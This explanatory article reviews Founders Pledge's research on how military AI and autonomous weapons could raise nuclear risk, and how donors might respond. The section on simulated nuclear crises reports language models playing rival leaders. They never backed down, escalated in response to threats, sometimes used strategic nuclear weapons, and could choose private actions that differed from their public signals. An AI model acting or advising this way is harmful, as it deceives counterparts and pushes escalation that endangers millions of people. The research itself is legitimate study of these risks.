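# Founders Pledge's work on military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear risk

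## Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl and how the research guides donors

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving and makes grants from its own funds. Its members pledge to donate part of their business proceeds, typically from selling a company. Christian Ruhl, who joined as a researcher in late 2021, studied how military uses of artificial intelligence could make war between nuclear powers more likely or harder to stop, and what private donors could do about it. Founders Pledge published his reports and used them to choose grants.

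By November 2026 the organisation had more than 2,300 members, who had pledged over $13.6 billion and donated over $1.9 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Help shape the future of high-impact philanthropy*. It had around 100 staff in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Donors cover its running costs, which were $11.6 million in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Unlocking extraordinary impact* lists Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker and Ruhl's later employer, among the organisation's supporters.

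Members pledge first and decide later where the money goes. Advisers start from the donor's values, as Hoeijmakers explains in *Our value discovery approach*, and then suggest causes and charities from a list that the research team has vetted. Members can ignore the list, and much of their money goes elsewhere. In 2022 they made $67 million in grants, of which $26 million went to opportunities that the researchers rated as high-impact, according to Founders Pledge's *2022 FP Impact Report*. The share for global risks a year later was lower, at $9.2 million out of $30.3 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Totals for money pledged or donated are therefore a poor measure of how much the research influenced giving.

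### From a report to a grant

Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* describes a process in which researchers first choose a problem, then compare ways of working on it, and finally assess the organisations doing that work. Ruhl described his own practice less formally in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread from September 2023. He said he read a lot, interviewed people who knew more than he did, followed up with others they suggested, and wrote a lot.

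The research can lead to donations in several ways. Advisers may suggest a recommended organisation to a member, who gives to it directly. The managers of a pooled fund may make a grant from money that many donors have contributed. In an advised grant, staff find and assess the project but an outside donor pays for it separately, so the grant does not appear in the fund's spending even if the fund's managers did all the investigating.

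The grant criteria for the fund that Ruhl managed include counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Managers also consider whether other funders have left a gap, how strong the organisation is, whether a policy opening is about to close, and whether the work could do harm, for instance by spreading dangerous information. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists these criteria without weights, so managers have to use a good deal of judgement.

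Ruhl wrote in *Election Candidate*, a 2023 fundraising appeal, that the research team's reports were the basis of the fund's grantmaking. The best-documented example is a later project on ending a nuclear war, which staff worked with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies to design. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* traces the proposal to Ruhl's research. Founders Pledge calls this active grantmaking, in which staff decide that a project should exist and then look for someone to run it.

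### Choosing problems and comparing grants

The first stage uses a test common among philanthropists of this school, known as importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance, which Founders Pledge calls "scale", is the size of the problem or the number of lives it affects. Neglectedness is how little money already goes to the problem, which matters because the first donors to a field can usually take the best opportunities. Tractability is whether there are proven or at least plausible ways to make progress.

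Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* compares funding for cancer and tuberculosis research. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million, or around twelve times as much per death. Tuberculosis is therefore the more neglected of the two, but this does not settle where the next dollar should go, because tuberculosis research might be harder to advance.

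Within a chosen problem, the researchers look for impact multipliers, which are features that make some giving opportunities more effective than others. Founders Pledge's *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* illustrates the idea with two invented organisations. BioPSA studies catastrophic biological risks and briefs the US government on them, while VaccDev develops vaccines against particular dangerous pathogens. Both address extreme threats, so neither has an advantage there. BioPSA has the advantage on two other features, because its work covers many threats instead of one pathogen and influences a government's much larger budget, while VaccDev has only its own resources.

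Calling these features "multipliers" implies that their effects multiply when combined. If two features each triple the good done per dollar and work independently, an organisation with both does nine times as much good per dollar as one with neither. If the features overlap, the figure is smaller. For example, an organisation that briefs governments may cover many threats because briefing costs little. A researcher who gives it full credit both for briefing governments and for covering many threats counts part of the same advantage twice.

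Charity evaluators in global health can use randomised trials to estimate lives saved per dollar, but nobody can run a trial on preventing a nuclear war. The climate researchers at Founders Pledge, who developed much of the multiplier approach before colleagues applied it to catastrophic risks, argue that funding options can still be compared because many of the large unknowns, such as how far advocacy outperforms paying for work directly, affect them in similar ways. A researcher can therefore have grounds for preferring one group to another while being very unsure how much good either does.

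Until about 2023 the organisation nevertheless tried to estimate absolute value for long-term risks. Staff met to score each opportunity in "Petrov points". A project earned one point if they expected each million dollars spent on it to raise the total value of the future by one hundred-millionth of one percent. They named the unit after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a satellite warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Founders Pledge dropped the system because it found it slow, hard to explain and unavoidably subjective. Ruhl's 2022 report on autonomous weapons dates from the period when the system was in use.

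The replacement, which the researcher Tom Barnes suggested in 2023, borrows the Elo ratings of chess. Researchers pit two opportunities against each other, argue from the multipliers about which is better, and record a win, a loss or a tie. A newcomer starts at 1000, and one comparison can move a rating by at most 32 points. In the standard chess formula the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

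and the winner gains 32 times the difference between 1 and that expectation. Founders Pledge then converts ratings to a display scale on which 1000 becomes 100 and every further 200 points means ten times as much. Suppose BioPSA is new and VaccDev stands at about 1156, or 603 on the display scale. BioPSA's expected score is 0.29, so a win earns it about 23 points and lifts its displayed rating from 100 to 130, which matches the published example.

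The procedure forces researchers to defend each judgement, and an unexpected result moves the ratings more than an expected one. The claim that 200 points equals a tenfold difference in impact is less trustworthy, because it comes from the choice of scale; each comparison records only which option is better, not by how much. Repeating a comparison also inflates the gap, since an option that wins every time keeps extending its lead even though nobody has learned anything new. Founders Pledge considers it an open question whether to record probabilities ("90% sure that A wins") instead of just wins. It keeps the actual ratings confidential, so outsiders have to judge grants by the published reasoning.

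### Ruhl and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

Ruhl studied international security before joining Founders Pledge. He took two master's degrees at Cambridge, in the history and philosophy of science and in international relations, and wrote dissertations on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy. He then managed a research programme on technology, power and the global order at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank. Founders Pledge says he joined in November 2021. He started as a researcher and later led its work on global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

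When Ruhl joined Founders Pledge, it already had a report on war between great powers, the states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. The *Great power conflict report* put the chance of a war at least on the scale of the Second World War at about one in three over the next hundred years. The estimate is closer to an informed judgement than a measurement, because it weights three statistical models by the researchers' confidence in each. The report encouraged donors to fund research and diplomacy on emerging technologies.

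On 26 October 2022 Founders Pledge launched the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) to act on this line of research. Ruhl (2022), in *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, listed its concerns: war between great powers; nuclear war, including weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons; risks from AI, from autonomous weapons to far more powerful future systems; and catastrophic biological risks. The fund focused especially on international stability, on the theory that relations between the great powers shape most of the other dangers. Founders Pledge also argued for pooling money on practical grounds, because some projects cost more than one donor can pay, some recipients prefer several backers, and a varied group of funders can lend an organisation credibility. Anyone may contribute, including people who are not Founders Pledge members.

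The sources do not make clear when Ruhl left Founders Pledge. He joined Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in June 2025 as a senior program associate in biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*. Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* gives the same date. Yet the GCR Fund's report for 2025 calls him "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026". Founders Pledge also advertised for someone to lead the programme and co-manage the fund "alongside Christian Ruhl" in *Cause Area Lead*, which had a deadline of 9 July 2025. Most likely, he changed employers in June and kept helping to run the fund into 2026, though the advertisement does not mention his new job.

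Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist by training and a former US diplomat, took over the programme. Founders Pledge's *Latest news* dates the announcement to 27 January 2026. By September, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* named Matt Lerner as Program Lead and did not list Prescott on the team. Her biography, Founders Pledge's *Libbie Prescott*, still described her as lead in November, but Ruhl's biography on the same website also kept his old title after he had left, so Lerner is probably in charge now. Lerner has headed the whole research team since July 2021, including while Ruhl wrote the reports.

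### Terms from military and nuclear policy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Center for AI Policy's *Report on Autonomous Weapons and AI Policy* (2024) uses nearly the same definition. In practice, autonomy comes in degrees. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that most weapons called autonomous have been either remotely operated with some help from AI or autonomous only within a very narrow scope. Newer designs reduce or remove the human role.

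Military AI is a wider category than autonomous weapons and covers any military use of AI, including software for detecting attacks or advising commanders. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, as long as the officer's approval is a real decision. Automation bias, which Petrov resisted in 1983, puts that in doubt because people tend to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement.

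The satellites that misled him were part of a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. NC3 includes the people, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. It must pass on genuine orders to maintain deterrence, without passing on false alarms that could start a war.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. It depends heavily on what each side believes about the other. Two states whose forces could both survive a surprise attack have little reason to act quickly. If one of them fears that an attack would destroy its weapons, or its ability to command them, within minutes, waiting looks dangerous even when neither government wants war.

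A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk that rivals will misread each other, such as giving advance notice of a missile test or agreeing on rules of conduct. These measures don't have to limit anyone's arsenal, which makes them easier to agree on than a disarmament treaty but also easier to abandon. The example given when the GCR Fund opened was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a proposed set of rules for encounters involving autonomous military systems.

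Ideas of that kind often start in a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting between experts and former officials of rival states. When serving officials also attend, it is usually called Track 1.5. Participants cannot commit their governments, so they can explore proposals that a negotiator could not safely raise, but anything they agree on still has to reach someone with authority. "Right of boom" refers to the period after the first nuclear weapon goes off, and to measures to limit the damage.

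### The main reports in order

Ruhl posted the first of the reports, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, on 19 May 2022. The later dates, up to 2024, are when Ruhl posted each piece to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in evidence-based giving.

- 26 October 2022: the launch of the GCR Fund.
- 24 January 2023: *Call me, maybe?*, on crisis hotlines between governments.
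- 14 February 2023: *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*.
- 25 July 2023: *Nuclear Risk and Philanthropic Strategy*, the long guide for donors.
- 31 October 2023: a companion guide to catastrophic biological risks.
- June 2024: two articles on hotlines between the United States and China, one of them about incidents involving AI.
- 9 July 2024: *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*.

Lerner returned to the first of these subjects in 2026, four years after the original report, with Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*

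## The 2022 report on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear risk

In his May 2022 report for Founders Pledge, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Ruhl argued that autonomous weapons are dangerous mainly because they make other disasters more likely. He called them a "threat multiplier" in the summary. A war between nuclear powers could kill millions or even billions of people, so a technology that raised the odds of one only slightly could do more harm that way than on the battlefield. The argument also applies to other military AI.

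Ruhl gave three reasons why he thought donors had overlooked the problem. The largest organisations in the field concentrated on humanitarian harm. The few people who studied automation bias or strategic stability had little money. The best-known proposal, a treaty banning "killer robots", seemed to him harder to achieve than some alternatives. He advised donors to pay for research on the strategic risks and for confidence-building measures. He also advised them to start with the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps through talks between two governments, and to worry less about including every country.

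### How military AI could lead to nuclear war

Ruhl's summary names four mechanisms, beginning with speed. Armed forces want AI partly because it can find a target or respond to an attack before the enemy reacts. Once one side has it, the other has a reason to take its own slower humans out of the process. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of "flash wars" that could escalate as quickly as a stock market flash crash.

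This applies less to nuclear weapons, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive however fast the defender's computers are, so a government gains little by deciding in seconds. The more plausible danger is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes leaders who fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or give commanders advance permission to fire. Where conventional and nuclear forces share networks, a conventional attack could also put the nuclear forces at risk. Horowitz directs Perry World House, where Ruhl used to work, so his agreement with Ruhl on several points is not entirely independent.

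The second mechanism is automation bias, which weakens the safeguard of keeping a human in charge. Horowitz describes experiments in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American forces fired on their own side because they placed too much confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of friend and foe. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* likens heavy automation to "pre-delegating" authority to a machine. Training seems to reduce the problem, since Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found overconfidence in AI mainly among people who knew a little about it.

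The third mechanism is complexity, which leads to accidents. Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples instead of writing its rules, so they cannot easily predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. A targeting algorithm trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, and operators may not notice, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, draws on an analysis of self-driving car crashes in San Francisco that found four types of failure: missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes and unexpected actions by others. A weapon could fail in any of these ways, and it would also face an enemy trying to confuse it, which is rare for a car.

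Autonomous weapons that fight each other add a further difficulty, because designers have a reason to make them less predictable. A commander wants to know how a weapon will behave, but an enemy who can predict its behaviour can exploit it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on these weapons, made this argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He concluded that such systems could react to each other in ways that nobody planned, and too fast for anyone to intervene.

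Longer testing and slower deployment would reduce all of these dangers, but a government that believes its rival is ahead may rush. This pressure to rush is the fourth mechanism, and Ruhl worried about its effect on the safety of future, more general AI as well as on weapons. Horowitz is less pessimistic because armed forces want their equipment to work, test it strictly, and dislike giving up control, above all over nuclear weapons. He expects the greatest risk when enthusiasm for an algorithm gets it into service before it is reliable. Current AI is probably at that stage for many military tasks.

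### False alarms and early warning

These mechanisms would do the most harm inside NC3. Suppose that AI software watches satellite data for missile launches. The numbers here are invented, purely as an illustration. In any given period the chance of a real attack is one in a million. The software never misses an attack, and it raises a false alarm in only one quiet period out of 10,000. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

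0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. Over 100 million periods there would be about 100 real attacks and 10,000 false alarms. An officer who has seen the software get 9,999 quiet periods out of 10,000 right could easily treat its alarm as near-proof of an attack, when it is almost certainly a mistake.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be real. If the chance of attack were one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time and wrong the other 9%. But leaders would also be quickest to act on a false alarm in a crisis.

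The arithmetic also shows how better technology could help. If a second sensor had the same false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first one's, both would give a false alarm together only once in 100 million periods, and a double alarm would be right about 99% of the time. Making the errors independent is difficult. As Horowitz notes, engineers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated attacks, because no large record of real ones exists. Two systems trained on similar simulations might share a blind spot, and an adversary might deceive both.

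AI could make nuclear war less likely in other ways. Faster recognition of a launch would give leaders more time to check whether it was real, and algorithms might avoid some mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. Governments could also trust AI too little. Horowitz expects a "trust gap" after early disappointments, in which people keep doubting the technology even though it has improved. A government might then reject a tool that would have exposed a false alarm.

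AI might also help a state track its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, which are meant to survive a first strike and hit back. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) lists the loss of confidence in these forces among the dangers of military AI. Horowitz doubts that AI will make these forces vulnerable soon. An attacker would have to find every launcher at once and strike before any moved. Underwater drones have too little power and communicate too poorly to follow submarines reliably.

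Nobody knows yet whether the good effects will outweigh the bad ones. Armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems, and Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim. He theorizes that states confident of surviving a first strike will be cautious about automating, while vulnerable ones such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, will be more tempted to do it. If he is right, Ruhl's advice to focus on the leading developers of autonomous weapons is incomplete, because talks between the United States and China would leave out some of the governments with the strongest reasons to automate a nuclear response.

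### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Simulations offer some evidence on how AI models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

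No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats produced counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out and it faced defeat.

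Each comparison had only three games per side, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. The deadlines gave the models more to lose by waiting but did not shorten their time to think, so the result is only loosely related to Ruhl's worry about faster decisions. The models also played heads of state, whereas a more realistic risk is a model that advises a human leader who trusts it too much. The tournament had no human players, but Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two studies give some reason to doubt that a model's advice would be cautious, but they don't measure how often a government would follow it.

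### A treaty or smaller steps

Eighteen months before Ruhl's report, Aguirre had recommended an international agreement to the same audience. Like Ruhl, he worried about escalation, but he thought an agreement could do a lot to reduce the risk and that lesser measures probably could not. His proposal would start by prohibiting weapons such as small drones designed to kill people, which are easy to abuse and of little military value to major powers. Defensive systems that shoot down missiles would generally stay legal, and states would negotiate over the cases in between. An agreement would also set a precedent for governing more powerful AI.

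Aguirre put the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, and the deaths in its first year at between one and seven billion. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of such a war by a tenth, expected deaths would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million. A critic replied under the essay that wars involving states kill about 87,000 people a year, so if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. The critic accepted that a 10% increase in nuclear risk would outweigh this but thought 10% too pessimistic.

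The disagreement therefore depends on how much autonomous weapons would raise the risk of nuclear war, which nobody has measured. A 13% increase would cancel out 650,000 saved lives on Aguirre's lowest figures, and an increase of less than 0.1% would do so on his highest.

Campaigners for a treaty have gained considerable diplomatic support. Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favour after eight years of United Nations talks, with the United States and Russia working together to oppose one. In 2024, 166 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), though such resolutions are not binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any others that pose the greatest risk to civilians and other people protected by the laws of war, and to regulate the rest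 strictly. In August 2026, after twelve years of talks had produced no treaty, the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) still described binding rules as urgently needed.

That record supports Ruhl's doubts. A treaty without the main military powers would do little about the risk of war between them. It would also leave much of the nuclear risk unaddressed, because a ban on weapons would not apply to early-warning software, and Aguirre had deliberately left military uses such as strategy and target identification out of his essay. But Ruhl was advising donors on where extra money would help most, and a treaty could be worth having even if working towards it was a poor use of the next grant.

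Confidence-building measures also have weaknesses. Horowitz supports an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information and notified each other about their movements. Founders Pledge mentioned a similar proposal when it launched the GCR Fund. Horowitz himself says the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Autonomous systems would be harder to cover, since an outsider cannot see how much of a drone's behaviour is automatic. Giving a rival advice that makes its AI more reliable may also make that AI a better weapon.

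States have agreed on some voluntary steps. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that both the declaration and the draft text that UN experts are negotiating address automation bias. The treaty talks therefore now cover at least one problem that Ruhl thought campaigners were neglecting.

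### Lerner's review in 2026

In a review for Founders Pledge four years after the report, Lerner compared parts of it with what had happened since. Ruhl had cited a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, about whether an autonomous assassination would take place by 2025. Metaculus settled the question as "no" in January 2025. Lerner called it a close call and pointed to drones in Ukraine, including early reports of one that locks onto Russian soldiers' faces and fires. These reports are evidence that the technology is getting closer, but they don't show that an autonomous assassination nearly took place, because killing soldiers in battle is different from assassination.

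The report had also used Aguirre's estimate that small autonomous drones could kill for $400 per death. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 to make and succeed half the time, or $200 per death, then doubled that to cover delivery. Lerner wrote that Ukrainian drones were "almost there", at around $1,000 per Russian soldier killed. That is two and a half times the estimate, and the figures are only roughly comparable, because people still pilot many of the drones in Ukraine and Aguirre was writing about mass-produced autonomous ones. Lerner also described the $400 drones as more cost-effective than nuclear weapons, but Aguirre had claimed only that they would be about as cheap per death to build and use, though far cheaper to develop.

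Lerner had more evidence about speed. He wrote that AI had helped the Israeli military find and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before, and that reliance on AI may already have made American decisions dangerously fast in Iran. If his account is right, military AI has sped up war much as Ruhl expected, mostly through software that helps people choose targets. This would not show that speed made either conflict escalate. The Iran example is especially uncertain, and Lerner offered it only as a possibility.

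Lerner ended with a newer Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that autonomous weapons would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That forecast concerns terrorism and crime more than war between states. None of his comparisons tests Ruhl's central claim, that military AI makes nuclear war more likely, and it is hard to see what could, short of a serious nuclear crisis.

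### Whether the field is still neglected

Ruhl argued for funding research because there was so little of it. There is now somewhat more. Horowitz cites several studies on AI and nuclear weapons from 2023 to 2025, including two from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Some of the main works he cites date from 2018 to 2020, so a small field already existed when Ruhl wrote. A month after his report appeared, *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* set out six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces could lead to escalation.

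More funders have also entered the field. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, helped pay for Horowitz's article. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the Future of Life Institute have both supported work on AI and nuclear risk. *AI nuclear integration*, an experimental study of automation bias, cites Ruhl's report and a 2023 publication by the institute as earlier warnings that leaders might rely too much on AI.

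The subject is therefore less neglected than it was in 2022, although a longer list of publications does not show how much funding they received. General surveys of the risks are no longer scarce, but researchers still know very little about how warning officers and political leaders under pressure respond to bad advice from an AI system. A donor who accepts Ruhl's argument would now do better to fund experiments on that question than another overview.

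## Limiting a nuclear war after it starts, and keeping crisis lines open

The 2022 report dealt with how military AI might help start a nuclear war. In 2023 Ruhl turned to what could still be done after the first weapon had gone off. He argued for this work in February in Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* and expanded the argument in July into a long guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*. In the guide, he told donors to aim to minimise the expected damage from nuclear war (Ruhl, 2023). That goal can lead to different choices than aiming for disarmament or trying to prevent any use of a nuclear weapon.

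He argues that the harm of a nuclear war rises faster than its size, and that nobody knows which measures reduce the risk. He therefore thinks donors should fund a range of approaches and favour those that others have neglected. He considers work on the period after first use among the most neglected.

### Why large wars matter most

The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 100 such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of about that size would kill 27 million people directly, and that over 250 million could starve. The famine would come from nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the earth.

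Some of this gap has little to do with the size of the war. The 27 million direct deaths are two to four times the proportional figure, probably because South Asian cities today are much bigger than Hiroshima was. Climate effects add a further factor of about ten, which scientists dispute. Reisner and colleagues modelled 100 weapons of the same size in 2018 and found cooling of half a degree at most, mainly near the poles. Xia and colleagues also assumed that farmers would not adapt, for example by switching crops. Ruhl answers that more than 100 million people could starve even if the estimates were twice as high as they should be. But if Reisner and colleagues are right, this war might not cause a global famine.

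Ruhl expects harm to rise most steeply among much larger wars, which could bring down global civilisation. He thinks such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but the survivors might never recover, or might recover under a totalitarian government. Harm probably levels off among the very largest wars, as attackers run out of useful targets.

Donors can accept his priority without settling any of this, because it requires only that large wars kill far more people than small ones. In his illustration, a nuclear terrorist attack kills 100,000 people and an all-out war kills a billion. All else equal, preventing the war is then 10,000 times as valuable as preventing the attack.

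Small nuclear wars would matter more if the first use of a nuclear weapon destroyed the taboo against using such weapons. Ruhl doubts that it would. After Syria used chemical weapons in the 2010s, other states did not take them up widely. But limits on bombing cities collapsed after only a few months in the Second World War. He concludes that the effect depends on whether other states punish the violation.

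### Spreading bets

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are very uncertain. Ruhl pooled several and got just under 1% a year, but he also cites a range from 0.1% to 10%. Experts disagree about whether a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would help. Even complete disarmament could backfire if states replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones, which can spread beyond anyone's control.

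Ruhl's response is "robust diversification", an idea he took from the climate researchers at Founders Pledge. Donors who follow it combine approaches that fail in different circumstances and favour those that still help when things go badly. If deterrence fails, for example, a way to stop escalation becomes far more valuable.

This is sensible, but it does less work in the argument than it seems to. A simplified version of the risk is

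expected deaths = chance of first use × chance of escalation × deaths in a large war

A 1% cut in any of the three terms saves the same number of lives. Spreading money across them makes the outcome less variable, but Ruhl's stated aim is to reduce expected deaths, and spreading money does that only if the later terms are cheaper to cut. The case for working on the later terms therefore depends mostly on how neglected they are.

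### How much money the field receives

Philanthropists were giving about $47 million a year to nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation, which supplied around $15 million of that, decided to leave the field. That left about $32 million a year, which Founders Pledge usually rounds to $30 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a likely replacement funder until it collapsed in late 2022. Its charitable arm had recommended a $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy that year, partly for nuclear work.

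More recent figures cover only parts of the field. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which funds projects worldwide, received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, against more than $68 million in promising proposals. It held a second call in May 2026. Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial diplomacy involving the United States receives only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. Longview and Founders Pledge both raise money for this work, so they have an interest in stressing the funding shortage, but the number of applications suggests that it is real.

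Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants to estimate the share of nuclear funding that goes to limiting a nuclear war after it starts. He counted every project that might qualify and arrived at one-thirtieth at most. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that he would be surprised if the share was that high.

The grants listed in the February report are even more imbalanced. The clear cases add up to roughly $12 million, of which about $11 million went to Rutgers and Penn State for research on the climate effects of nuclear war and on emergency food. Only about $1 million went to work on stopping a war rather than surviving one, through projects on controlling escalation or on rules for nuclear command systems.

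Ruhl treats the 30-to-1 ratio as a possible impact multiplier. A dollar spent on limiting nuclear war after first use would do 30 times as much good only if that work were equally important and tractable, and if returns fell in proportion to the money already spent. The ratio also leaves out government spending. *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts total spending on nuclear risk at around $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality, so philanthropy supplies about 3% of it. US Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, studies some of the same questions. Acton sees this as a reason for outsiders to study them too, because it is easier to change policy on a subject that officials already care about.

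Neglect is a good sign only when other funders have bad reasons for staying away. Acton attributes the neglect to politics. He says people on the left do not want to admit that a nuclear war might be controllable, since that could justify new low-yield weapons, and people on the right are afraid of looking like Dr Strangelove. Neither reason is evidence of whether the work would succeed.

### The break-even calculation

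In an appendix to the guide, Ruhl estimated the cost of saving a life by doubling philanthropic spending on nuclear security. He warned readers not to take the result literally. The calculation has these steps:

1. The cost is $32.1 million, the total of nuclear security grants in 2021.
2. The risk comes from forecasts on Metaculus. Ruhl took the chance that a nuclear war kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 and converted it to an annual rate. Forecasters gave such a war a 5% chance of killing more than 95%.
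3. World population is 9 billion. Every catastrophe below the 95% mark counts as killing exactly 10%, or 900 million people, and every worse one as killing 8.55 billion.
4. Doubling the spending cuts the chance of both kinds of catastrophe by 1%.
5. The cost per life is $32.1 million divided by the fall in expected deaths.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted his estimate back to him as about $1,550 per life saved. Working backwards from that figure gives about 20,700 lives saved a year, 2.07 million expected deaths a year without the extra money, and a 0.16% annual chance of catastrophe.

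Ruhl then asked how small the cut in risk could be before donors would do better to give cash to very poor people. Cash mostly improves lives rather than saving them, so he converted deaths into units of wellbeing. A simpler comparison uses his estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for $3,845. At that price, $32.1 million saves about 8,350 people, or 0.4% of 2.07 million, so doubling nuclear spending would have to cut the risk by 0.4% to do as well as malaria nets.

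The 1% in the fourth step is a guess, and Ruhl acknowledges that the entire calculation depends on it. If the true figure were 0.1%, saving a life would cost $15,500, four times the malaria figure. He gives no evidence for choosing 1% over 0.1%. The calculation also doesn't support his preference for work after first use, because it assumes that spending of every kind doubles and applies the same 1% to both sizes of catastrophe. At best, it shows that a very small effect on the risk would justify the money.

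### What Ruhl would fund

Ruhl's first choice was a research project lasting several years on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China. Cold War theory assumed two main rivals, but the Pentagon projected in 2022 that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. James Scouras, a nuclear risk scholar at Johns Hopkins University who reviewed the guide, says that forces large enough to deter either rival alone might not deter both attacking together. Building larger forces to deter a joint attack could start an arms race. Ruhl thought that $250,000 to $500,000 a year would pay for good work at one institution and that $1 million to $10 million could change the field. He wanted to include conservative think tanks so that the results would also reach Republican administrations.

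The project would also study how to limit a war if deterrence failed. Ruhl notes that the aims of deterring a war and limiting one often conflict. For example, a threat of uncontrolled escalation may deter an attack, but carrying it out would be a terrible response to one.

His second choice was a call for proposals on the period after the first use of nuclear weapons. One subject would be whether different targets, smaller explosions or different burst heights could reduce soot while still deterring an enemy. Others would be civil defence, such as food stockpiles, and recovery after a war. He also suggested work on keeping a war in Korea or South Asia limited, and on what Chinese experts think about escalation. Another neglected problem, how to end a nuclear war, became the subject of a later grant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed how to keep a democratic government in control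 afterwards.

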